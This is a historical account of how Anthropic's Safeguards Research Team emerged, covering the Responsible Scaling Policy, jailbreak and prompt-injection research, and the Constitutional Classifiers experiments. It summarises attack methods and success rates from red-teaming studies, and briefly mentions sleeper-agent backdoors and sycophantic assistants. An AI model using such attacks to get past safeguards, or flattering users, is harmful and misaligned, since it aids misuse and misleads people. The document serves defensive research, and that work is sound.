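# The origins of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team

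## Jailbreaks, Anthropic's safety commitments and its alignment researchers before 2025

The Safeguards Research Team is a group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Its members study how to stop people misusing those models, and how to detect misuse, or a model pursuing its own aims, after release. Anthropic introduced the team, then led by Mrinank Sharma, in early 2025, after the release of a jailbreak defence called Constitutional Classifiers. Other researchers at the company, especially a group around Ethan Perez, had worked on the same problems in 2023 and 2024.

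### Jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks for the murderer's name, but when the reader asks for a letter of apology from the murderer to the victim's family, signed in full, it writes one. That request is a jailbreak, though it may work for only one book. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain. The reader would have one if phrasing any question as a crossword clue got the chatbot to reveal the ending of nearly every novel in the publisher's catalogue.

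If the reader then spoils the books for everyone else, that is misuse, which means harm that a person does with a model's help. Harm that comes from the model's own aims is a separate problem. If the publisher hires people to attack the chatbot and find its weaknesses before readers do, those people are red teaming it.

A chatbot trained to refuse a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond in situations like those it was trained on, but an attacker can invent a situation unlike any of them. Anthropic acknowledged the general problem in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), writing that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless".

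Six months later Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of public commitments that tie stronger protections to more capable models. In it, Anthropic (2023) judged that someone able to retrain a model could "almost certainly" remove its refusal training for under 1% of the original training cost. Jailbreaking is a different weakness because it requires only a text box, but both are possible because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company told its evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and model theft were possible, and so to measure dangerous abilities on versions without any safety training.

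These are planning assumptions, and they don't include a figure for how often jailbreaks succeeded against Claude. Still, a company has little reason to understate how well its own product's refusals work. In 2023, Anthropic already supplemented refusals on claude.ai with a classifier, a model that scores text, to detect harmful prompts and answers.

### What the policy required at ASL-3

The 2023 policy covered only catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic named two sources of such risk. One was a model that spreads and acts autonomously, against the intent of its designers or users. The other was misuse, such as individuals using a model to help them create cyber threats or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats.

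Anthropic then defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 for misuse if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. A model's refusals did not affect this classification, which was meant to describe the model's knowledge and capabilities. Refusals counted only afterward, when Anthropic had to show that it could safely deploy an ASL-3 model.

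The central requirement for that step was that the defences pass a test. "World-class experts", working with prompt engineers, would attack the whole system with its refusal training and misuse detection in place. The defences would pass if the experts could not extract information good enough, and often enough, to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, and ruled out students and generalists as testers. In its post on the new policy, Anthropic contrasted this condition with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which a company could keep even if its defences failed.

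Several further duties surrounded the test:

- Anthropic would add classifiers or similar technology on top of refusal training, as "defense in depth".
- It would keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and monitor use by its own staff as well.
- It would patch any jailbreak that enabled catastrophic harm promptly, for instance within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. If an attacker needed a month to turn a leak into a weapon, that would leave about two weeks.
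- It would red-team every form of access that it offered. Anthropic warned that a model might never pass if customers could fine-tune it without moderation or download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

From September 2023, Anthropic was publicly committed to holding back its most capable future models until experts could not break their defences, but there was no established method for building such defences. Anthropic acknowledged that compliance with the higher levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs", and committed to pausing its scaling or delaying releases if its safety work fell behind. It thought the ASL-3 constraints might become relevant within a year or two. The lack of an established method is the clearest reason in the policy for Anthropic to fund research on adversarial robustness, the study of how well a system keeps behaving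 as intended when someone tries to make it fail.

Anthropic's progress report of 20 May 2024, *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, described ASL-3 as a standard for models with which "even a low rate of misuse could be catastrophic". By that standard, a high average refusal rate offers little protection. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and an attacker tries 100 wordings of the same request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will probably do better.

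Anthropic's response in May was to combine refusal training with classifiers on the user's prompt, the model's answer and the conversation as a whole, and to patch jailbreaks as they were discovered. It planned to scale up its research on classifiers. It also noted that a practical system must balance robustness against cost and the experience of ordinary users.

The revision of 15 October 2024 restructured the policy. "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards instead of a class of model, and "Capability Thresholds" determined when each set applied. For misuse, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to show that its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".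 The seven criteria for this required the company to map the threats, layer its defences, pass red-teaming, repair breaches quickly and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working. Anthropic also had to set terms for any trusted users who received a version with fewer safeguards, and document that the same standard held on other companies' platforms.

The new red-teaming criterion reads more loosely than its predecessor. It required only that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. It no longer specified dozens of hours or world-class experts, and a footnote left the hours, the level of access and the pass mark open. Anthropic described its new safeguard requirements as "less prescriptive and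 more outcome-focused", and argued that a principled pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. A sceptic could fairly reply that success is easier to claim without a fixed measure. But the defence was hardly easier to build, since it still had to withstand persistent attackers.

The word "consistently" also implies that universal jailbreaks mattered most. A person trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long chain of questions, so a trick that works once is of limited use, but a universal jailbreak would work for the whole chain. The revised policy already reflected this concern at the lower level, where the standard safeguards for all of Anthropic's models at the time included a bug bounty (a cash reward for outsiders who report flaws) specifically for universal jailbreaks.

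Alongside the revision, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 misuse defences, in four layers. Access controls would fit the safeguards to the type of user. Classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time, updating an answer's score as the model wrote it so that users would not have to wait for a check at the end. Slower monitoring would follow, in which a cheap model might scan traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The last layer was procedures for detecting new jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them. Much of this was engineering, but the plan ended with a list of problems that still needed research, including "enhancing adversarial robustness" and the balance between security and usefulness.

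Inadequate jailbreak defences could have hurt Anthropic commercially by preventing it from releasing a model. If Anthropic could not meet the deployment standard for a model that needed it, it could use temporary measures, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model in the risky domain. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model, though it could continue training as long as the security safeguards were adequate. This situation had not arisen by the end of 2024, because every Claude model still fell under ASL-2. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 standard later, for Claude Opus 4, according to a recruitment post by its Safeguards staff, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*.

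### Alignment Science in 2024

Alignment Science, the Anthropic group that studies how to keep advanced models safe and honest, did part of the work on these requirements. Its name began as a label for a kind of research. In March 2023 Anthropic sorted its projects into three areas: capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new methods for training models to behave well) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). It likened the last two to a blue team and a red team. It listed red teaming under alignment science, but put scaling up automated red teaming, in which a model writes the attacks, under alignment capabilities. Jailbreak research fits both areas, since it involves breaking defences and building better ones.

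By May 2024, Anthropic had one or more Alignment Science teams. A company report that month named Alignment Science, Security, and Trust and Safety as the three groups developing the ASL-3 standard. The report came out eight days before Alignment Science's best-known recruit announced his move, so the alignment researchers were already involved in misuse defence before he joined.

The recruit was Jan Leike. At OpenAI he had led the Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI, together with Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and Leike left soon after, complaining that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) recounted. On 28 May he announced on X that he was joining Anthropic. Axios (2024) quoted his list of subjects for the new team:

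- scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly;
- weak-to-strong generalization, which means getting a strong model to behave well when only a weaker supervisor is available to train it;
- automated alignment research.

Jailbreaks were not on the list. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, relayed a press report that Leike would answer to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and that the company's existing scalable-oversight researchers would move under Leike. This is second-hand, but it suggests that Anthropic assembled the team partly from existing staff.

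Leike ran only part of Alignment Science. He wrote on his personal page that he "co-lead[s]" it, and Sam Bowman, a computer scientist on leave from New York University, described his own group and Leike's as "twin teams". Leike's page also lists more subjects for his team than the May announcement did, adding "robustness to jailbreaks". The page is undated, but it mentions TIME magazine's 2024 list of influential people in AI, so it dates from September 2024 at the earliest and could have been written after 2024. His team may have taken up the subject after May, or he may have left it out of the announcement, which was a short post.

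A third group did a different kind of red teaming. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced his team, with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid, in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Their job was to attack the company's alignment methods and evaluations and to demonstrate how its strategy could fail. Anthropic listed the team separately from Alignment Science in May 2024 but put the stress-testing programme inside Alignment Science that October, so the group's boundaries were either changing or loosely defined.

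Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) gives the clearest account of who was responsible for what. Trust & Safety was "responsible for developing deployment safeguards". Alignment Science contained "sub-teams responsible for developing ASL-3+ safety measures", along with others for stress-testing and for evaluating models' capacity for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic did not name the sub-teams or their leaders. The two descriptions overlap, because a jailbreak classifier is both a deployment safeguard and an ASL-3 safety measure.

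The same announcement named Kaplan to succeed Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the revised policy, the officer approves deployments based on the safeguards assessment and checks whether the work has enough resources. Kaplan therefore had to judge the jailbreak defences, and if the press report of May was right, Leike also reported to him. Later in 2024, Anthropic opened a pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 outside researchers to work full-time with its staff for six months. Adversarial robustness was the first of three example subjects in the advertisement.

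## What the papers of 2022 to 2024 show about Ethan Perez's robustness work

Ethan Perez was studying attacks on language models before Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then checked the replies and found tens of thousands that were offensive. Human testers are expensive, which limits how many cases a developer can try, but a model can write them in bulk. Most of Perez's later robustness projects also use this automated red teaming.

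Perez joined Anthropic as a research scientist in 2022, according to *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. That year he and 35 others co-wrote *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The study collected 38,961 human-written attacks on language models. Models trained on human feedback were harder to attack the larger they were, while the three other types of model showed no such trend.

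### A robustness team by April 2024

The earliest dated source for a robustness team under Perez is an interview posted on 10 April 2024, *How I select alignment research projects*. Perez told two other researchers, "Currently my team is working on adversarial robustness." He added that the team had recently finished the "sleeper agents" paper, which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model. Perez had posted about that paper in January, and he described it in the interview as a large part of his work over the previous six to twelve months. So robustness was probably a new focus for an existing group.

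The team's start date is unknown. An undated 80,000 Hours profile calls it "the adversarial robustness team". MATS is a training programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors such as Perez. Its profile *Ethan Perez*, also undated, describes a team with a wider range of subjects, including AI control (limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model could do).

In the interview, Perez linked his choice of topic to the idea behind responsible scaling plans. Without robustness, he said, "bad things will actually happen in the world". He was much less certain about which method to use. His team could train the model to withstand attacks, add a separate monitor, or use the model's internal workings, and he wanted experiments to guide the choice.

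One of the interviewers, Henry Sleight, was already working on the training option. Perez was mentoring him through the Astra Fellowship, which was based at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers. Sleight's project was to find "a good fine-tuning recipe for robustness".

### Testing defences on a single subject

A later project, funded by Astra and with Sleight among its authors, compared training with monitoring. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping people make a bomb. They released the paper in December, but the newest model they tested dates from 13 May and they consulted three of their web sources later that month, so they probably did much of the work in the spring and summer.

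They stated the problem formally. Given a model M, a developer must produce a defended version, M_d, that meets two conditions:

- no attacker who spends up to $2,000 on queries can get competent bomb-making help from M_d;
- M_d is at least as capable as M at everything else.

Without the second condition, a model that always returned a blank answer would count as a perfect solution. An answer counted as "competent" only if it went well beyond Wikipedia's basic description, added something the attacker had not supplied, and would enable a middle-school student to build a lethal device.

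The researchers graded answers by hand. If they had used an automatic grader, a developer could have installed that same grader as a filter and scored perfectly. They also gave attackers more access than an ordinary user has, including the written instructions for each classifier.

Refusal training held up well against known attacks. Of the seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, only the two versions of GPT-3.5 were vulnerable to any of 321 published jailbreaks. An automated attack did slightly better, succeeding about 2% of the time against GPT-4o and less often against the others. But prompts the researchers wrote themselves worked on every model, in 20% to 40% of attempts on the Claude 3 models and at least 90% on the GPT models. These percentages are rough because the researchers graded only ten answers per model.

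They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 known attacks, mixed with ordinary requests. Before this training, the automated attack had produced 338 suspicious answers. Afterward, it produced only one across three fine-tuned versions, a false alarm. The hand-written prompts still worked on all three versions, in 10%, 50% and 60% of attempts. The models had learned to refuse attacks similar to those in their training data, but not attacks of a different kind.

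The third defence was a classifier that checks the exchange and replaces a harmful answer with a refusal. With most classifiers, the developer chooses a threshold score above which to block. Wang and colleagues lowered each threshold until the classifier caught every successful jailbreak, then counted how many harmless requests it also blocked. If a jailbreak scores only 0.2, the classifier must block everything that scores 0.2 or more, including many harmless requests. They considered a classifier broken if it blocked more than 5% of them.

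All five existing classifiers passed the tests with the published jailbreaks, but only GPT-4o, instructed to act as a classifier, passed those with the hand-written prompts. It then failed completely against a prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for instructions. The researchers concluded that the underlying model's greater ability had brought a new weakness.

### What the transcript classifier added

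Wang and colleagues then built their own classifier, also from GPT-4o. It was a transcript classifier, which reads the user's request together with the model's answer, whereas an output classifier reads only the answer. Some existing classifiers already read both. The new one added three precautions, mostly against prompt injection:

- Software put the whole transcript into capital letters and enclosed it in tags containing random strings, so that the classifier could tell the material it was judging from its own instructions.
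- The classifier reasoned in writing through a checklist, beginning with whether anyone was trying to manipulate it.
- A separate program read the completed checklist. It blocked the answer if any item came back "yes", or if the classifier departed from the expected format.

The team opened the system to the public as a challenge, and participants found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts. The researchers used these attacks to improve the classifier's instructions. The final version withstood the hand-written prompts, the prompt injection and the automated attacks, while blocking about 0.1% of harmless requests.

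The researchers' classifier failed on one of the 321 published jailbreaks, which got through consistently. Because the classifier had no adjustable threshold, the only way to stop that attack was to refuse everything, so the paper gives it a refusal rate of 100%. That figure exaggerates the weakness, though by the researchers' own definition a single reliable jailbreak is enough to break a defence. The comparison also favours their classifier, because they repaired its instructions after successful attacks but left the older classifiers as they were. They relied on it, too, to identify which automated attacks had worked, so they could have missed any that fooled both classifiers.

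Existing classifiers had caught the jailbreak that got past Wang and colleagues' new classifier. The researchers thought they had reached the limits of hand-written instructions, so they suggested fine-tuning their classifier on examples.

### Retraining a guard after a few attacks

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues assumed that every defence will eventually fail. Outsiders had publicly broken even some of the strongest ones within hours of release. A company could watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each new type after seeing a few examples, rather than try to build a perfect defence. Anthropic's policy already required it to patch serious jailbreaks promptly, and this project tested how well that could work. The most successful method in the paper was fine-tuning a classifier.

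The researchers placed a guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of each of three chatbots. The guard read every prompt and decided whether to let it through. Their best method updated the guard in four steps:

1. Collect at least one successful example of a new attack.
2. Ask another language model to summarise the trick, then to write a similar prompt for a different harmful request. Repeat this up to 1,000 times.
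3. Fine-tune the guard on the original example, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.
4. Adjust the blocking threshold so that the guard refuses about as many harmless prompts as it did before.

The researchers called the second step "jailbreak proliferation". If the detective-novel publisher caught the request for a murderer's signed apology, for example, it could have a model write hundreds of similar requests about other novels. The guard could then learn to recognise both the original wording and the trick behind it.

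To measure the effect, the team built a benchmark from six published attack strategies. They ran each one on separate sets of 100 harmful requests, so that the guard could not succeed by memorising the requests. They tested the guard against the same strategies it had seen and, because real attackers would adapt, against altered versions. They also counted how many ordinary chatbot queries the system refused.

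Given a single example of each strategy, the guard reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered ones. Most of the benefit came from the model-written imitations. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time without them, on average across both tests, and about 1.3% of the time when the guard had the full set. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less, and not consistently.

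The other four methods did worse overall. One had a model write text-matching rules, which worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones.

These results can be reconciled with the bomb experiment because the altered attacks were variations on strategies that the guard had already seen, and fine-tuning had also worked in the earlier study when new attacks resembled old ones. Neither study suggests that training on old attacks prepares a model for an unfamiliar one. Peng and colleagues instead proposed retraining each time a new attack is discovered, which leaves a period in which that attack works.

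They acknowledged that this would be inadequate if a single harmful answer could cause great damage. It also depends on the company noticing the jailbreak, which the researchers assumed would happen in the benchmark. The low refusal rate may also be somewhat optimistic, because the harmless queries for training and testing came from the same collection.

### Sharma, MATS and the shared authors

Mrinank Sharma was the last author of *Rapid Response*. He joined Anthropic in August 2023, after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The American Bazaar gives the same date, citing his LinkedIn profile.

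Sharma's earlier work with Perez was on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. They traced it partly to human raters, who were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Perez was the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. Sharma had studied sycophancy during his doctorate, so he and Perez may well have started working together before Anthropic hired him.

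In 2024, Perez and Sharma were the only people to appear on all four of the main jailbreak papers connected with this group, two on defences and two on attacks. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, released in April with 34 authors, described a universal jailbreak that worked even on models fine-tuned to refuse earlier attacks (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In December, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that an automated attack with 10,000 attempts per request could get harmful answers to 78% of test requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% from GPT-4o.

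Bylines like these show who worked together, but not who reported to whom or when Anthropic made decisions about its teams. A shared byline also does not mean that a project belonged to Perez's team. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, for example, also lists Jared Kaplan, Evan Hubinger and many others from across the company.

People outside Anthropic, often working through MATS, did much of the hands-on work. John Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch, who led *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, all listed MATS as an affiliation, and Anthropic contributed funding and computing credits. Sleight, also at MATS, worked on three of the four papers. Alwin Peng began *Rapid Response* during the programme and was at Anthropic by the time it came out.

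Peng, Sharma, Meg Tong and Erik Jones, who had each worked on at least one of the four papers, were later among the ten people Anthropic named as the first members of the Safeguards Research Team. The other six had not worked on any of the papers. Hughes, who helped lead two of them, was not on the list.

### How supervision passed from Perez to Sharma

The author statements also show Sharma taking on more responsibility. In the bomb-defence project, Perez "led the initial direction" and Sharma was one of several advisers. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Perez advised during the first half of the project, and Sharma was the main supervisor during the second.

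*Constitutional Classifiers*, released in January 2025, describes a similar change. Perez supervised the first stages with support from Sam Bowman, and Sharma supervised the later stages with support from Jan Leike, Kaplan and Perez. Sharma had already helped define the project's direction, along with Perez, Kaplan, Tong and Jesse Mu. The paper credits Perez and Sharma equally as advisers.

Neither statement gives a date for the change, but the two projects appeared within about two months of each other, so Sharma probably took over both during 2024. The change in supporters could mean that the classifier project moved between Bowman's and Leike's teams, which were separate within Alignment Science. But senior researchers often help with projects outside their own groups, and Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, had his own reasons to be interested in a jailbreak defence.

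The January paper gave its authors' affiliation as "Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic". That affiliation also covered Leike, Kaplan and Perez, none of whom Anthropic included when it introduced the team, so the author list was not a list of the team's members.

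## The Constitutional Classifiers experiments that led to the team's launch

Wang and colleagues had ended their bomb-defence project by suggesting that someone fine-tune a classifier like theirs. Sharma and colleagues did so, though they too began with classifiers that worked from written instructions, which they had outside groups attack. They had also tried training the chatbot itself to resist attacks that had succeeded, but the training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

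The defence had to stop universal jailbreaks without refusing many harmless requests, and it had to be cheap and quick enough for a commercial product. The researchers also wanted to be able to adapt it to new dangers, so they started from written rules.

### From written rules to training data

The rules form a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For the detective-novel chatbot, it might permit authors' lives and the history of the genre, and restrict murderers' names and summaries of final chapters. In Anthropic's own example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Listing permitted content helps limit over-refusal because it gives the classifier examples of harmless content close to the forbidden subject.

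The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. Models and software rewrite these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
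3. In an automated red-teaming step, a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several turns of conversation.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests, which they collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

Peng and colleagues had generated imitations of an attack after catching it. Anthropic could use a constitution to generate examples before anyone attacked. When a new danger appeared, it could edit the rules and run the process again.

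### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier checks the whole prompt and determines whether to block it. The researchers also trained it to block requests for encoded answers, which the output classifier might not be able to decode.

The output classifier has a harder job because it must judge answers as they stream to the user, as Anthropic had planned in October 2024. It gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). If a score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The researchers trained the classifier to minimise this loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

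L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ L_BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

- T is the number of tokens in the complete answer.
- y is the correct label: 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.
- pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after seeing only the first k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful.
- L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong estimate. For a harmful answer it equals −ln(pₖ), which is about 0.1 if the classifier estimated 90% and 2.3 if it estimated 10%.
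- L_NTP is the ordinary training loss of a language model, which penalises bad guesses about the next token. It acts as a restraint on overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

Because the sum covers every position, a classifier that flags a harmful answer only at the last word is still penalised for all the earlier words. Raising its score earlier reduces the penalty.

The researchers changed the definition of pₖ during training. At first it was the score at token k, so every token contributed to learning and training was stable. In use, however, the highest score so far is what matters, because the system can't reverse a decision to cut off an answer. Training on that maximum from the start could be unstable, since the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token. They therefore blended the two, shifting gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

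Raj Agarwal, Rob Gilson and Alex Silverstein implemented the streaming classifiers, with support from Kevin Lin and Nikhil Saxena, according to the paper's author statement. None of the five is listed as a core contributor, and Saxena is not in the author list. Their teams are not given. Still, the researchers' defence had to run while Claude was answering, and they depended on other engineers to make it work. That helps explain why Anthropic tied the new research team to the people who run deployment.

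### Two months of human red teaming

The first full test used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model against CBRN questions. Anthropic ran it as a bug bounty through the platform HackerOne. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Each participant tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. A model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer earned money if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

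Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the figure on usage logs, adjusted to match the hours participants reported, so it may be too high. The participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about their hours.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example by earning points with long answers full of loosely related material. The researchers thought such answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

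One report did seem to succeed on every question, but this was because a mistake in the deployment software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

The researchers estimated how much partial success would help an attacker by modelling the development of a weapon as a sequence of steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the attacker needed detailed answers for ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers called their model illustrative. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker could look for a missing step elsewhere.

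More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, far above the 5% limit that Wang and colleagues had set for harmless requests. The red teaming alone therefore could not show whether a usable product could be equally robust.

### A version that refused less

The researchers then built a second version, whose constitution covered chemical weapons. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the blocking thresholds and rewrote the training examples in more ways. They also fine-tuned the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model.

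This time the researchers tested with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of them succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had discarded prompts that did not work even on a helpful-only model, so the 86% is not a typical failure rate. For the comparison, they used types of attack left out of the training data, including some entirely new ones.

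In a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

The two sets of results come from different systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the usable version had faced only automated tests in the paper. The researchers also ran the improved method on a sample of the old red-teaming prompts. It let through fewer attacks than the prototype and refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, but the researchers cautioned that nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

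Sharma and colleagues listed other limits too. Their participants represented only some of the people who might attack a model, and the bounty paid out for answers with half the detail, which gave participants little reason to look for stronger attacks. The grading did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker. The tests covered only a chatbot and a fixed set of questions. The researchers expected further testing to expose weaknesses, and recommended combining the classifiers with monitoring and the rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues.

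### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one per level. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

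Anthropic reported on 13 February that 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another entry borderline and the other two not to qualify. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

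Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it could investigate suspicious users and update its defences. These are fair points, but a determined attacker could also keep trying for longer than a week. The bounty and the demonstration involved similar amounts of effort, but only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak, so the bounty's result did not guarantee that a later version of the system would be as robust.

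### Activation with Claude Opus 4 and a cheaper successor

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had developed input and output classifiers to meet that standard, according to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Five months later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by people. The classifiers, as a defence against jailbreaks, were therefore central to the policy's first real application.

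*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), the successor paper, described a structural weakness in the first design. One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, so attackers could exploit the connection between them. Successful attacks often made the model less capable, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another, and a future attack might reduce capability less.

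The researchers made three changes. The first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt, as the transcript classifier of Wang and colleagues had done in 2024. This made attacks harder but took 50% more compute. The second added a classifier that used less compute to screen all traffic and pass only the exchanges it flagged, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then led to a second check instead of a refusal.

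The third change replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes text, it computes many internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Since Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

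Training the probe exposed a problem with the earlier loss, which penalised the classifier for calling the opening of a harmful answer harmless, even when a harmless answer could begin with the same sentence. The new loss gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the result.

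Red teamers attacked all four designs with eight CBRN questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to first design | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
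| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final design needed about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, the baseline for Cunningham and colleagues' headline figure, and about 28 times less than the first design. Anthropic said it added roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also described the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in 2025. In the newer comparison, the drop was smaller, from 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates. The researchers measured the 0.05% rate in a month-long "shadow" run, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it.

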